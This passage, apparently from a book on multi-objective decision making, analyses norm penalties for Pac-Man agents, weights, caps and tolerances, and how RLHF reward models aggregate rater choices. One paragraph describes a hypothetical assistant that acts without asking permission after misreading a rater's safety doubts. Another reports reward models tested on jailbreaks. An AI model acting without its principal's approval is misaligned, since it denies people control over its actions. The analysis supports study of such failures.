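The merchant study found its penalties by computing the convex hull, which is not feasible for this game. Neufeld and colleagues instead searched for good penalties, running 100 trials for each set of norms. In each trial, a program picked penalties between 50 and 5,000, trained five agents with them, let each agent play 1,000 games and rated the results. It used the ratings from earlier trials to choose the next penalties. Training one agent for 20 million steps, the longest they allowed, takes about five hours on a single processor core, so a full search at that length takes about 2,500 hours of computing.

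The rating adds up the game score and the compliance with each norm:

rating = average score / highest possible score + sum of bʷ × compliance over all norms

Compliance is 1 if the agent never breaks the norm and 0 if it breaks it as often as possible. The exponent w is the norm's rank, with higher ranks for more important norms, and two norms can share a rank. The designer chooses the base b, which is at least 1, and Neufeld and colleagues chose 10. When the hungry norm has rank 2 and the vegetarian norm rank 1, their weights are 100 and 10, and the game score has a weight of 1. The base determines which penalties the search selects, and the agent receives only those penalties.

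A large enough b would reproduce strict priority, so Neufeld and colleagues deliberately kept b small. In the garage example, suppose reaching the destination adds 1 to the rating, avoiding a collision adds b, and the chance of a collision while driving is p. Driving then rates b(1 − p) + 1 and staying rates b, so the car drives if p is less than 1/b. With b = 1,000,000, it accepts any risk below one in a million. With b = 10, the value used for Pac-Man, it would set out with a 9 per cent chance of a collision. Softening the priority lets the car leave the garage, but somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable for a trip.

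To see how much b mattered, Neufeld and colleagues went back to the trials for the hungry and vegetarian norms and worked out which penalties would have been best at other values of b. As b rose, the best penalties made Pac-Man meet the hungry deadline only marginally more often, while it ate many more orange ghosts. Its score also rose, because ghosts are worth points. These two norms don't contradict each other, so the problem has the same source as in the garage. With a high b, a slightly better chance of obeying the top norm outweighs many violations of the lower one. The trials came from a search for penalties that do well at b = 10, so they may not include the best ones for other values.

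### What the agents did

For the final tests, Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 new agents in each condition and let each play 10,000 games. They used new agents instead of reporting the best trial from the search because the best result in a search is usually partly due to luck.

Without norms, both algorithms won about 85 per cent of their games and ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. With the vegan norm, both ate fewer than one ghost per hundred games. DQN won 93 per cent of its games and PPO 89 per cent, but their average scores fell from about 1,490 to 869 and 839 respectively. With the permission added, DQN used it fully, eating 1.9 blue ghosts and 0.05 orange ones per game. PPO ate only 0.7 blue ghosts per game, probably because it had trouble distinguishing the two ghosts. With the hungry norm alone, DQN broke it in 12 per cent of games and PPO in 6 per cent.

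When the hungry and vegan norms conflict, the best Pac-Man can do is eat exactly one ghost in time. PPO came close. It broke the hungry norm, which had the higher priority, in about 4 per cent of games, ate 1.03 ghosts per game and won 82 per cent. DQN broke the hungry norm in about 41 per cent of games, ate 0.09 ghosts per game and won 18 per cent.

Pac-Man breaks the hungry norm only by reaching 100 points without having eaten a ghost. DQN, whose average score was 44, broke the norm in 41 per cent of its games and ate a ghost in at most 9 per cent. In the remaining games, at least half of the total, it complied because it never reached 100 points.

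The search had found these penalties using PPO and DQN reused them, so DQN's results here do not show that it cannot handle conflicting norms. When Neufeld and colleagues added the norm about standing still, the search again used PPO, but with the new penalties DQN broke the hungry norm in only 12 per cent of games, ate 0.86 ghosts per game, won 77 per cent of games and stood still every time it was supposed to.

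The search can also miss better penalties. For the hungry and vegetarian norms, DQN with the main set of penalties broke the hungry norm in 17 per cent of games and ate 0.21 orange ghosts per game. An alternative set reduced these figures to 8 per cent and 0.05, but lowered the average score by about 40 points. With b = 10, the norms' share of the rating rises from about 91.7 to 102.0, out of a possible 110, so the alternative penalties were clearly better by Neufeld and colleagues' own standard.

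DQN, trained on images of the game, learned the vegan, vegetarian and hungry norms separately, but training failed when the hungry and vegan norms conflicted. The penalty for missing the deadline comes long after the moves that caused it, which makes the connection hard to learn.

One game is enough to show that strict priority can sacrifice a lot for little gain, and that a search can find usable penalties when they can't be calculated exactly. Applied to the merchant, the same search found different penalties from the exact method but led to the same behaviour. However, the Pac-Man results can't be used to choose b for a car. Nothing in the game determines how many orange ghosts are as bad as a missed deadline, so the designers could choose 10 without defending it.

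The method also works only if violations are common enough to count. Each trial covered 5,000 games. A violation that happens once in 100,000 games would be absent from about 95 per cent of such trials, and the rating would show perfect compliance. The car's collisions are therefore harder to measure this way than a deadline missed in 4 per cent of games.

### Weights, caps and tolerances

Moderate weights are one way to soften a strict order. Engineers also use caps, which treat every level above some threshold as good enough, and tolerances, which ignore small differences. Alcaraz gives an example on which all three can be tried. An agent has three possible actions:

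| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 20 |
| c | 0.2 | 15 |

Strict priority selects a. Alcaraz would rather have an agent that can accept a small risk of a violation for a greater reward, as c offers. Suppose that the designer tries a weight of 12 points per violation, a cap that counts anything up to 0.9 expected violations as acceptable, and a tolerance that ignores differences of up to 0.9. The agent then chooses as follows:

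| Actions available | Weight of 12 | Cap at 0.9 | Tolerance of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a | a | a |
| a and c | c | c | c |
| b and c | c | c | b |
| a, b and c | c | c | c |

With the weight, actions a, b and c score 10, 8 and 12.6, so the ranking is always c, a, b. Like any fixed score, this rules out a cycle. However, it requires setting an exchange rate of 12 points per violation, which strict priority was meant to make unnecessary.

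### Good enough

Tercan and Prabhu (2024) define the capped order in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. The designer ranks the objectives and sets a threshold for each one except the last. The agent replaces any value above its threshold with the threshold, then compares the resulting lists lexicographically. In Alcaraz's example, a and c both meet the threshold, so they tie on violations and c wins on reward, while b misses the threshold and comes last. Caps cannot create a cycle, because each action has the same capped list whatever other actions are available, and a lexicographic order of fixed lists is transitive.

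For the car, the designer might count any trip with a collision risk below one in 100,000 as safe. The car can then leave the garage without the designer having to decide how many journeys are worth one collision. But it will stay in the garage rather than make a trip with a risk of 1.1 in 100,000, however urgent the trip is. Below the threshold, the car gets no credit for further safety, so it will accept more risk to arrive a second earlier. A threshold is easiest to defend when there is an independent reason for it, such as a legal limit.

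The cap has to apply to the probability of a collision, because a single trip either ends in a collision or does not. The cap is therefore a limit on an average, like the animal's limit on its safety balance, and it can violate independence in the same way.

The threshold also has to be low enough to matter. In 2022, Neufeld used a threshold for the Pac-Man agent that would not move, but set it at zero violations. No agent can do better than zero, so the threshold changed nothing and the priority remained strict.

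With caps, as with the nonlinear scores in the treasure search, Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. Tercan and Prabhu found that the capped versions of Q-learning did badly on a common kind of task, in which the main objective is to reach a goal and the others concern the route. They propose an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. It improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, while trying not to worsen the objectives ranked above it.

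### Close enough

Tolerances appeal to designers because they seem to need less justification than weights. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) gives typical tolerances of 0.01 to 0.05 for objectives on a scale from 0 to 1. It argues that hardly anyone could explain why two objectives should have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 rather than 0.67 and 0.33. That is a fair point, but a tolerance of 0.05 is also a value judgement, because it lets the agent give up 0.05 of the more important objective for any gain at all on the next one.

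Tolerances can also create cycles. With a tolerance of 0.9, the agent in Alcaraz's example prefers c to a, because they differ by only 0.2 violations and c brings more reward. It prefers b to c for the same reason, since their difference of 0.8 is also within the tolerance. But a and b differ by 1, which exceeds the tolerance, so the agent prefers a, which has fewer violations. Tversky's semiorder example has the same structure, with IQ points in place of violations.

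Alcaraz's own procedure keeps every action within the tolerance of the best one available, then chooses among these by reward, rather than comparing actions in pairs. The planner in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) works in much the same way. An agent that follows this procedure makes a definite choice from any set of actions, but its choices from different sets may be inconsistent. From all three actions it picks c, but if a becomes unavailable, it switches to b, even though it would not have chosen a. It switches because the limit on violations depends on which actions are available. With a available, the agent accepts up to 0.9 violations, and without a, it accepts up to 1.1.

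A further problem is that small concessions add up. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, introduced tolerances, which they call slack, because they found strict priority too rigid: it rejects even a large saving in cost for a minimal risk. They proved that if an agent may fall short of the best value by η at each step, its total shortfall is at most η/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. To keep the total below δ, the designer should therefore allow only

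η = (1 − γ) × δ

With γ = 0.99, a total tolerance of 0.3 violations allows 0.003 per step. A tolerance of 0.3 at every step could let the agent fall short by as much as 30 in total. Tercan and Prabhu object that tolerances small enough for the guarantee to hold are usually too small to express what users want.

Alcaraz tested a tolerance of one violation on a simulated taxi. The strict taxi kept off the pavement, while the tolerant one cut across a corner of it and earned more but committed one violation. The taxi's discount factor was 0.99, so Wray and colleagues' bound guarantees only that the tolerant taxi would fall short by at most 100 violations. It committed only one because of the layout of the streets.

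Schiehl's results with tolerances were mixed. In a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost, his five deep-learning agents won 95 per cent of their games and ate 6 ghosts in 5,000 games. In a larger maze, a similar agent won 3 per cent of its games and ate 1,188 ghosts in 1,000 games, more than the 1,080 eaten by an agent with no norms. The larger-maze result is weak evidence about tolerances, because the agent without norms also played badly there, winning 17 per cent of its games, and Schiehl lacked the computing power to try many other settings.

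A designer can keep the advantages of a tolerance without the cycles by applying it only once. She works out the fewest violations any policy can achieve over a whole run, adds the number she will tolerate, and uses the total as a fixed cap. Wray and colleagues add that the order of priorities can depend on circumstances. In their example, a semi-autonomous car gives strict priority to roads on which it can drive itself when its driver is tired. When the driver is alert, the car puts travel time first but accepts a somewhat longer trip to use those roads.

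## Language models trained on a single score

The designers of the merchant and of Pac-Man knew what they were counting, but nobody can write down a formula for a good chatbot answer, so developers often estimate a score from people's choices. Raters choose between pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a number that fits those choices. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high numbers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

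### Fitting scores to choices

The usual reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which Drago and colleagues extended to raters who cannot choose. When raters must choose, it is

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

where r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers. Answers with equal scores should each win half the time, a lead of 1 should win 73 per cent of the choices, and a lead of 2 should win 88 per cent.

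Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising a loss, the average of −log P(chosen answer over rejected answer). A neural network computes the scores from the text, so it can also score answers that no rater has seen.

At the minimum, the formula predicts as many wins for each answer as it actually had. If an answer won more often than predicted, a higher score would fit the data better, and if it won less often, a lower score would. So when every pair comes up equally often, the answer with the largest share of wins gets the highest score, regardless of which answers it beat. Ranking by share of wins is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. It gives the same order as awarding points for rank, which left the three job applicants tied.

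### Raters whose majorities form a cycle

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) use the standard example of three equal groups of raters. One group ranks three answers A-B-C, another B-C-A and the third C-A-B, just as the three criteria ranked the job applicants. Two-thirds majorities therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

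Each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so it wins half overall. The reward model therefore gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. More data cannot correct this. The model's average loss is 0.693, while a table that recorded the two-thirds win rate for each pair would have a loss of 0.637. The scores don't show the cycle, though anyone can still find it in the data by tallying the results for each pair.

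If three answers in a cycle get equal scores, the language model would go on giving each as often as before, because developers normally add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. But a slight improvement to one answer can break the tie, as in the small-improvement argument. Suppose A+ is a slightly better version of A, and every rater ranks it just above A. Each answer can now win up to three comparisons per rater, and the average number of wins is 2 for A+, 1.67 for C, 1.33 for B and 1 for A. With enough training, the language model will give A+ almost every time, although two thirds of the raters prefer C to it. B and C also no longer have equal scores, although no rater has changed her mind about them.

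### The Borda count against the majority

A reward model can also rank answers differently from the majority when there is no cycle. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters rank three answers X-Y-Z and 40 per cent rank them Y-Z-X. X beats both Y and Z by 60 to 40. But if first place earns 2 points and second place earns 1, Y averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 points, X averages 1.2 and Z 0.4. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores also put Y first, at about 1.55 to X's 1.24, with Z's score set at zero.

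| Choice | Raters who make it | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 60% | 42% |
| X over Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y over Z | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that most people will choose Y over X, but most people choose X. The error comes from Z. Every rater puts Y above Z, which raises Y's score, and the model uses that same score to compare Y with X. Without Z, X would have the higher score. This is another case of rank reversal, in which Z, an answer that nobody puts first, has the same effect as the hopeless applicant.

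The model's choice of Y is defensible, because 40 per cent of raters put X last and nobody puts Y last. But the developers did not choose this way of settling the raters' disagreement. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for collective decisions. It also cites Dai and Fleisig's caution that an election has separate candidates, while a language model has a vast range of related answers and changes as the data come in. Examples with three answers show how the rule can go wrong, but they do not show how often this happens.

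### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks outcomes by Borda count when the choices depend on something the reward model cannot observe. This hidden context, as they call it, may be the rater's identity, the day of the week, or the criterion the rater had in mind. Their proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a score function that can take any shape, and a small penalty on large scores, which ensures the loss has a single minimum.

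The assumption about pairs matters because the winner can depend on how often the developers collect choices for each pair. If they collect choices between X and Y more than twice as often as choices for each of the other two pairs, X gets the higher score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues compare the Borda count with average utility, using the example of a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college. The chatbot could mention the Pell Grant, which helps American students from low-income families. Suppose that 20 per cent of users come from such families and gain 10 points from hearing about the grant, while the others lose 1 point because they would rather read something else. Mentioning it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average, but 80 per cent of the choices favour answers that omit it, so the reward model learns to score those answers higher. Siththaranjan and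 colleagues do not claim that average utility is always the better guide, since following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The two methods agree if hidden context only adds random noise of the same kind to every answer. In general, no method can recover the order of average utilities from choices alone. The reward model can rank the options in the wrong order even when every majority vote matches the order of average utilities. Suppose that the 60 per cent in the earlier example value X at 10, Y at 1 and Z at 0, and the 40 per cent value Y at 2, Z at 1 and X at 0. The averages are 6 for X, 1.4 for Y and 0.4 for Z, which matches the majority votes, but the reward model still puts Y first.

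Raters who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the 60 per cent pretend to rank the answers X-Z-Y, their preferred answer, X, wins with an average of 1.2 points, against 1.0 for Z and 0.8 for Y.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of mixing two criteria, using a public set of choices in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness choices, one on the harmlessness choices and one on both. They then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

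| Choices used in training | Scores the harmful answer higher | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row learns a range of possible scores for each answer, and the cautious score is the value that only 1 per cent of the range falls below. An answer that does well on one criterion and badly on the other has a wide range, so its cautious score is low. The improvement comes from using the cautious score. When Siththaranjan and colleagues used the same model's average score instead, the harmful answer scored higher in 32.1 per cent of cases. They note that one could also train a separate model for each criterion and combine the two openly, but only if somebody had recorded which criterion each rater used.

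### How often majorities cycle

Liu and colleagues say that a reward model captures people's preferences if, for every pair of answers, it gives the higher score to the one the majority prefers. They show that, if no vote is tied, such a model exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Checking for cycles of three answers is enough, because any longer cycle includes three answers that form a cycle themselves.

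Cycles are fairly rare with three answers but hard to avoid with many. Liu and colleagues found by simulation that, with three answers, about 6 per cent of the ways to divide raters among the six possible rankings produce a cycle. If three raters rank 30 answers at random, the answers can be sorted into ten separate triples, each with a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, as the job applicants did. The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or 44 per cent. With 300 answers, it is more than 99 per cent. Liu and colleagues prove that, with three or more raters, the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of answers grows.

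Their theorem assumes that each rater has a strict ranking of all the answers and that raters draw their rankings independently. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. In a more general version, called the Luce model, each answer has a weight. A rater fills her ranking from the top, picking each answer from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed bounds however many answers there are. If they lie between 1 and 10, for example, no answer can beat another more than about 91 per cent of the time (10/11). Real answers differ by more than that, since almost everyone prefers a correct answer to gibberish. Wider bounds would allow for this but weaken the guarantee for any given number of answers.

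Under the theorem, every cycle is also a failure, even one among answers that the language model should never give. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them, with majorities of 53, 52 and 51 per cent. A Bradley–Terry model would also put the fourth answer first, so the cycle below it would do no harm. It matters more whether some answer beats all the others. Under the same assumptions, the chance of this also falls towards zero as the number of answers, n, grows. The rate is close to 1/√n for three raters and closer to 1/n for many raters.

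### Learning from pairs without a score

Liu and colleagues recommend Nash learning, a method that Google DeepMind introduced, which does without a reward model. It has two stages:

1. A neural network learns to estimate, for any two answers, the probability that people prefer one to the other.
2. Two language models answer the same requests, and each learns to maximise the probability that people prefer its answer.

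The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither language model can do better by changing its answers. In symbols, a policy π should maximise

the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′)

where π′ is any policy the opponent might use. For the three equal groups, the equilibrium is to give A, B and C a third of the time each. If 90 per cent prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C and 60 per cent prefer C to A, it is to give A and B a sixth of the time each and C two thirds. Any single answer then wins exactly half its contests with the mixture. The neural network still contains the cycle, but the language model does not go round it, because its mixture is fixed.

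When the votes have no ties, the equilibrium is a single answer if and only if that answer beats every other by a majority. Liu and colleagues conclude that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences, since such winners are improbable under their assumptions. When there is a winner, however, Nash learning always gives that answer, whatever the minority prefers. In the 60–40 example, it always gives X, the answer that 40 per cent of people like least, while the reward model always gives Y. A mixture doesn't help minorities much either. With the three equal groups, each person gets her favourite answer a third of the time and her least favourite another third, because the language model does not know which group she belongs to.

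Liu and colleagues base their case for Nash learning on theorems about the equilibrium. The theorems assume that the penalty for moving away from the starting model shrinks to zero, but developers keep some penalty in practice, which can preserve variety under either method. The theorems also do not show how close a trained language model comes to the equilibrium, or whether people would like its answers better.

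### Raters who have to choose

A cycle among groups can arise even if each rater has a complete ranking. Benavoli and colleagues consider a rater whose ranking is incomplete. She cares about two things, say helpfulness and safety, and finds some answers incomparable. If she must choose between them, she adds up each answer's advantages with whatever weights come to mind, and the weights vary slightly each time.

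Let d₁ and d₂ be the first answer's advantages in helpfulness and safety. She gives helpfulness a weight w and safety 1 − w, so she picks the first answer when w·d₁ + (1 − w)·d₂ is positive. If w has an average of t and a standard deviation of τ, and varies only a little, the chance of this is roughly

Φ[(t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, this gives:

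| Advantage in helpfulness and safety | Chance that she picks the first answer |
|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 100% |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 100% |
| 3 and −2 | 84% |
| 3 and −3 | 50% |

She never contradicts herself when one answer dominates, even by a small margin. When the criteria conflict, she sometimes reverses her choice, and a program that assumes a single score counts the reversals as mistakes. Ordinary careless mistakes would follow a different pattern. Under a Bradley–Terry model, she would pick the better answer only 56 per cent of the time when the average scores are 0.25 apart, as in the second row.

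The misreading could affect whether an assistant asks for permission. Suppose the assistant is certain of her average scores, and its proposal is better than the status quo by 3 in helpfulness but worse by 2 in safety. It calculates an overall gain of 0.5. If it asks, she will refuse 16 per cent of the time, which reduces the expected gain to 0.42. Because the assistant has mistaken her doubts about safety for errors, it acts without asking.

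Benavoli and colleagues propose letting raters say that two answers are incomparable. They prove that, under this approach, asking a rational rater is never dominated by acting alone or doing nothing. This is weaker than proving that asking is best. If the assistant's proposed action and the present state are incomparable, acting without permission may not be dominated either, so the assistant still needs a rule that makes it ask.

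They call the current procedure flawed from the start because it generally forces raters to choose. The criticism is fair, but their proof covers only raters whose weights vary. A rater who always used the same weights would look perfectly consistent, and her forced choices would not show that she had found any of them hard. A fourth answer, "incomparable", would also be hard to interpret. Drago and colleagues note that a rater may choose it because the request is ambiguous or she lacks information, not because her criteria conflict.

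*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues against treating human preferences as basic. One can accept much of this and still use scalar rewards in narrow contexts. If a program only turns speech into text, the number of wrong words is a reasonable score, and raters will seldom find two transcripts incomparable. A general assistant has to handle requests on topics as different as spelling and divorce, and one set of weights is much less likely to suit them all.

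### Adding up several rewards

Developers often train a language model on several rewards at once, such as one for a correct answer and one for the right format. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to the same request. It scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

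With several rewards, the simplest approach is to add them up and then normalise the total. *GDPO* (2026) proposes to normalise each reward within the group before adding. In this example, each answer either earns a reward or does not:

| Answer | Correct | Right format | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
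| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

Adding the rewards before normalising them gives the correct answer in the wrong format the same advantage as the two wrong answers in the right format. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover the method, calls this reward collapse. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captions, proves that adding first always maps many combinations of rewards to one signal, and that normalising first generally keeps them distinct. *Decomposer* (2026), on turning music into computer programs, gives another reason to normalise first: a reward that varies a lot can dominate the total even when the other rewards have substantial weights, as happened when the taxi engineer switched to tenths of a point.

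*GDPO* then rescales the summed advantages over a whole batch of requests so that they do not grow with the number of rewards. It reports more distinct advantage values in all its settings. When a language model was trained to call other software in a fixed format, training converged better on both format and correctness, and correctness kept improving throughout.

The second result is the better evidence, because having more distinct values is not an improvement in itself. A designer who thinks format matters as much as correctness should want the first three answers to get the same signal. Adding the scores first loses information only as any weighted sum does.

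Normalising first also has a drawback, because the relative weight of the rewards then depends on the group. In the table, correctness counts for more because only one answer is correct. If two answers were correct and only one had the right format, the advantages would be reversed, with 0.73 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0.42 for a correct answer in the wrong format. In a group of two, the better answer on each reward would gain the same amount however large its lead. This is the same rescaling within a pair that produced the job applicants' cycle. Larger groups reduce the effect but don't remove it. Adding first never changes the order of two answers in this way, because it subtracts the same average from every total and divides by the same number.

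### A checklist with the wrong maximum

Adding up a checklist loses detail, because nine yes-or-no items have 512 possible results but only ten possible totals. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a small language model to write research proposals using nine checklist items, and tries to give five of them priority. A judge, also a language model, scores each item 1 if the proposal fully meets it and 0 if not. The five primary items are grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, attention to risks, and method. The four secondary items are layout, writing, innovation, and length.

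*EvoIdeator* calls its reward lexicographic. The printed formula is:

- if the proposal meets at least four primary items, the reward is the number of primary items met;
- otherwise, the reward is the number of all items met.

| Primary items met | Secondary items met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

A proposal that meets all nine items scores 5, while one that meets three primary and all four secondary items scores 7, the highest score possible. Because each proposal gets a fixed score, the ranking cannot contain a cycle, but it violates dominance and is therefore not lexicographic. This is probably not a misprint, because the accompanying text also says that the reward counts only primary items once a proposal meets nearly all of them. The rule was meant to stop secondary items from diluting the signal, but it removes up to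 four points just as the proposal improves.

After one round of written feedback, the trained model's proposals met about 3.2 primary items on average. Meeting four primary items instead of three lowers the reward whenever a proposal also meets at least two secondary items. If the training code uses the printed formula, training will often have discouraged the improvement that the priorities were meant to produce.

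The trained model still did better than the untrained one, which met about 2.7 primary items after feedback. Below the threshold the reward is a plain count, so it encourages progress up to three primary items. *EvoIdeator* attributes the trained model's poor length score to the priority of the primary items, but feedback alone can lower that score. The untrained model's average length score fell from 0.41 to 0.33 after feedback, and the average for Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model, fell from 0.81 to 0.50. The main experiments do not compare the formula with a plain count or a true priority order.

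A true priority order would be easy to write by giving 5 points for each primary item and 1 for each secondary item, so that all four secondary items together could not outweigh one primary item. The proposal that meets all nine items would then score 29, and the one that meets three primary and four secondary items would score 19.
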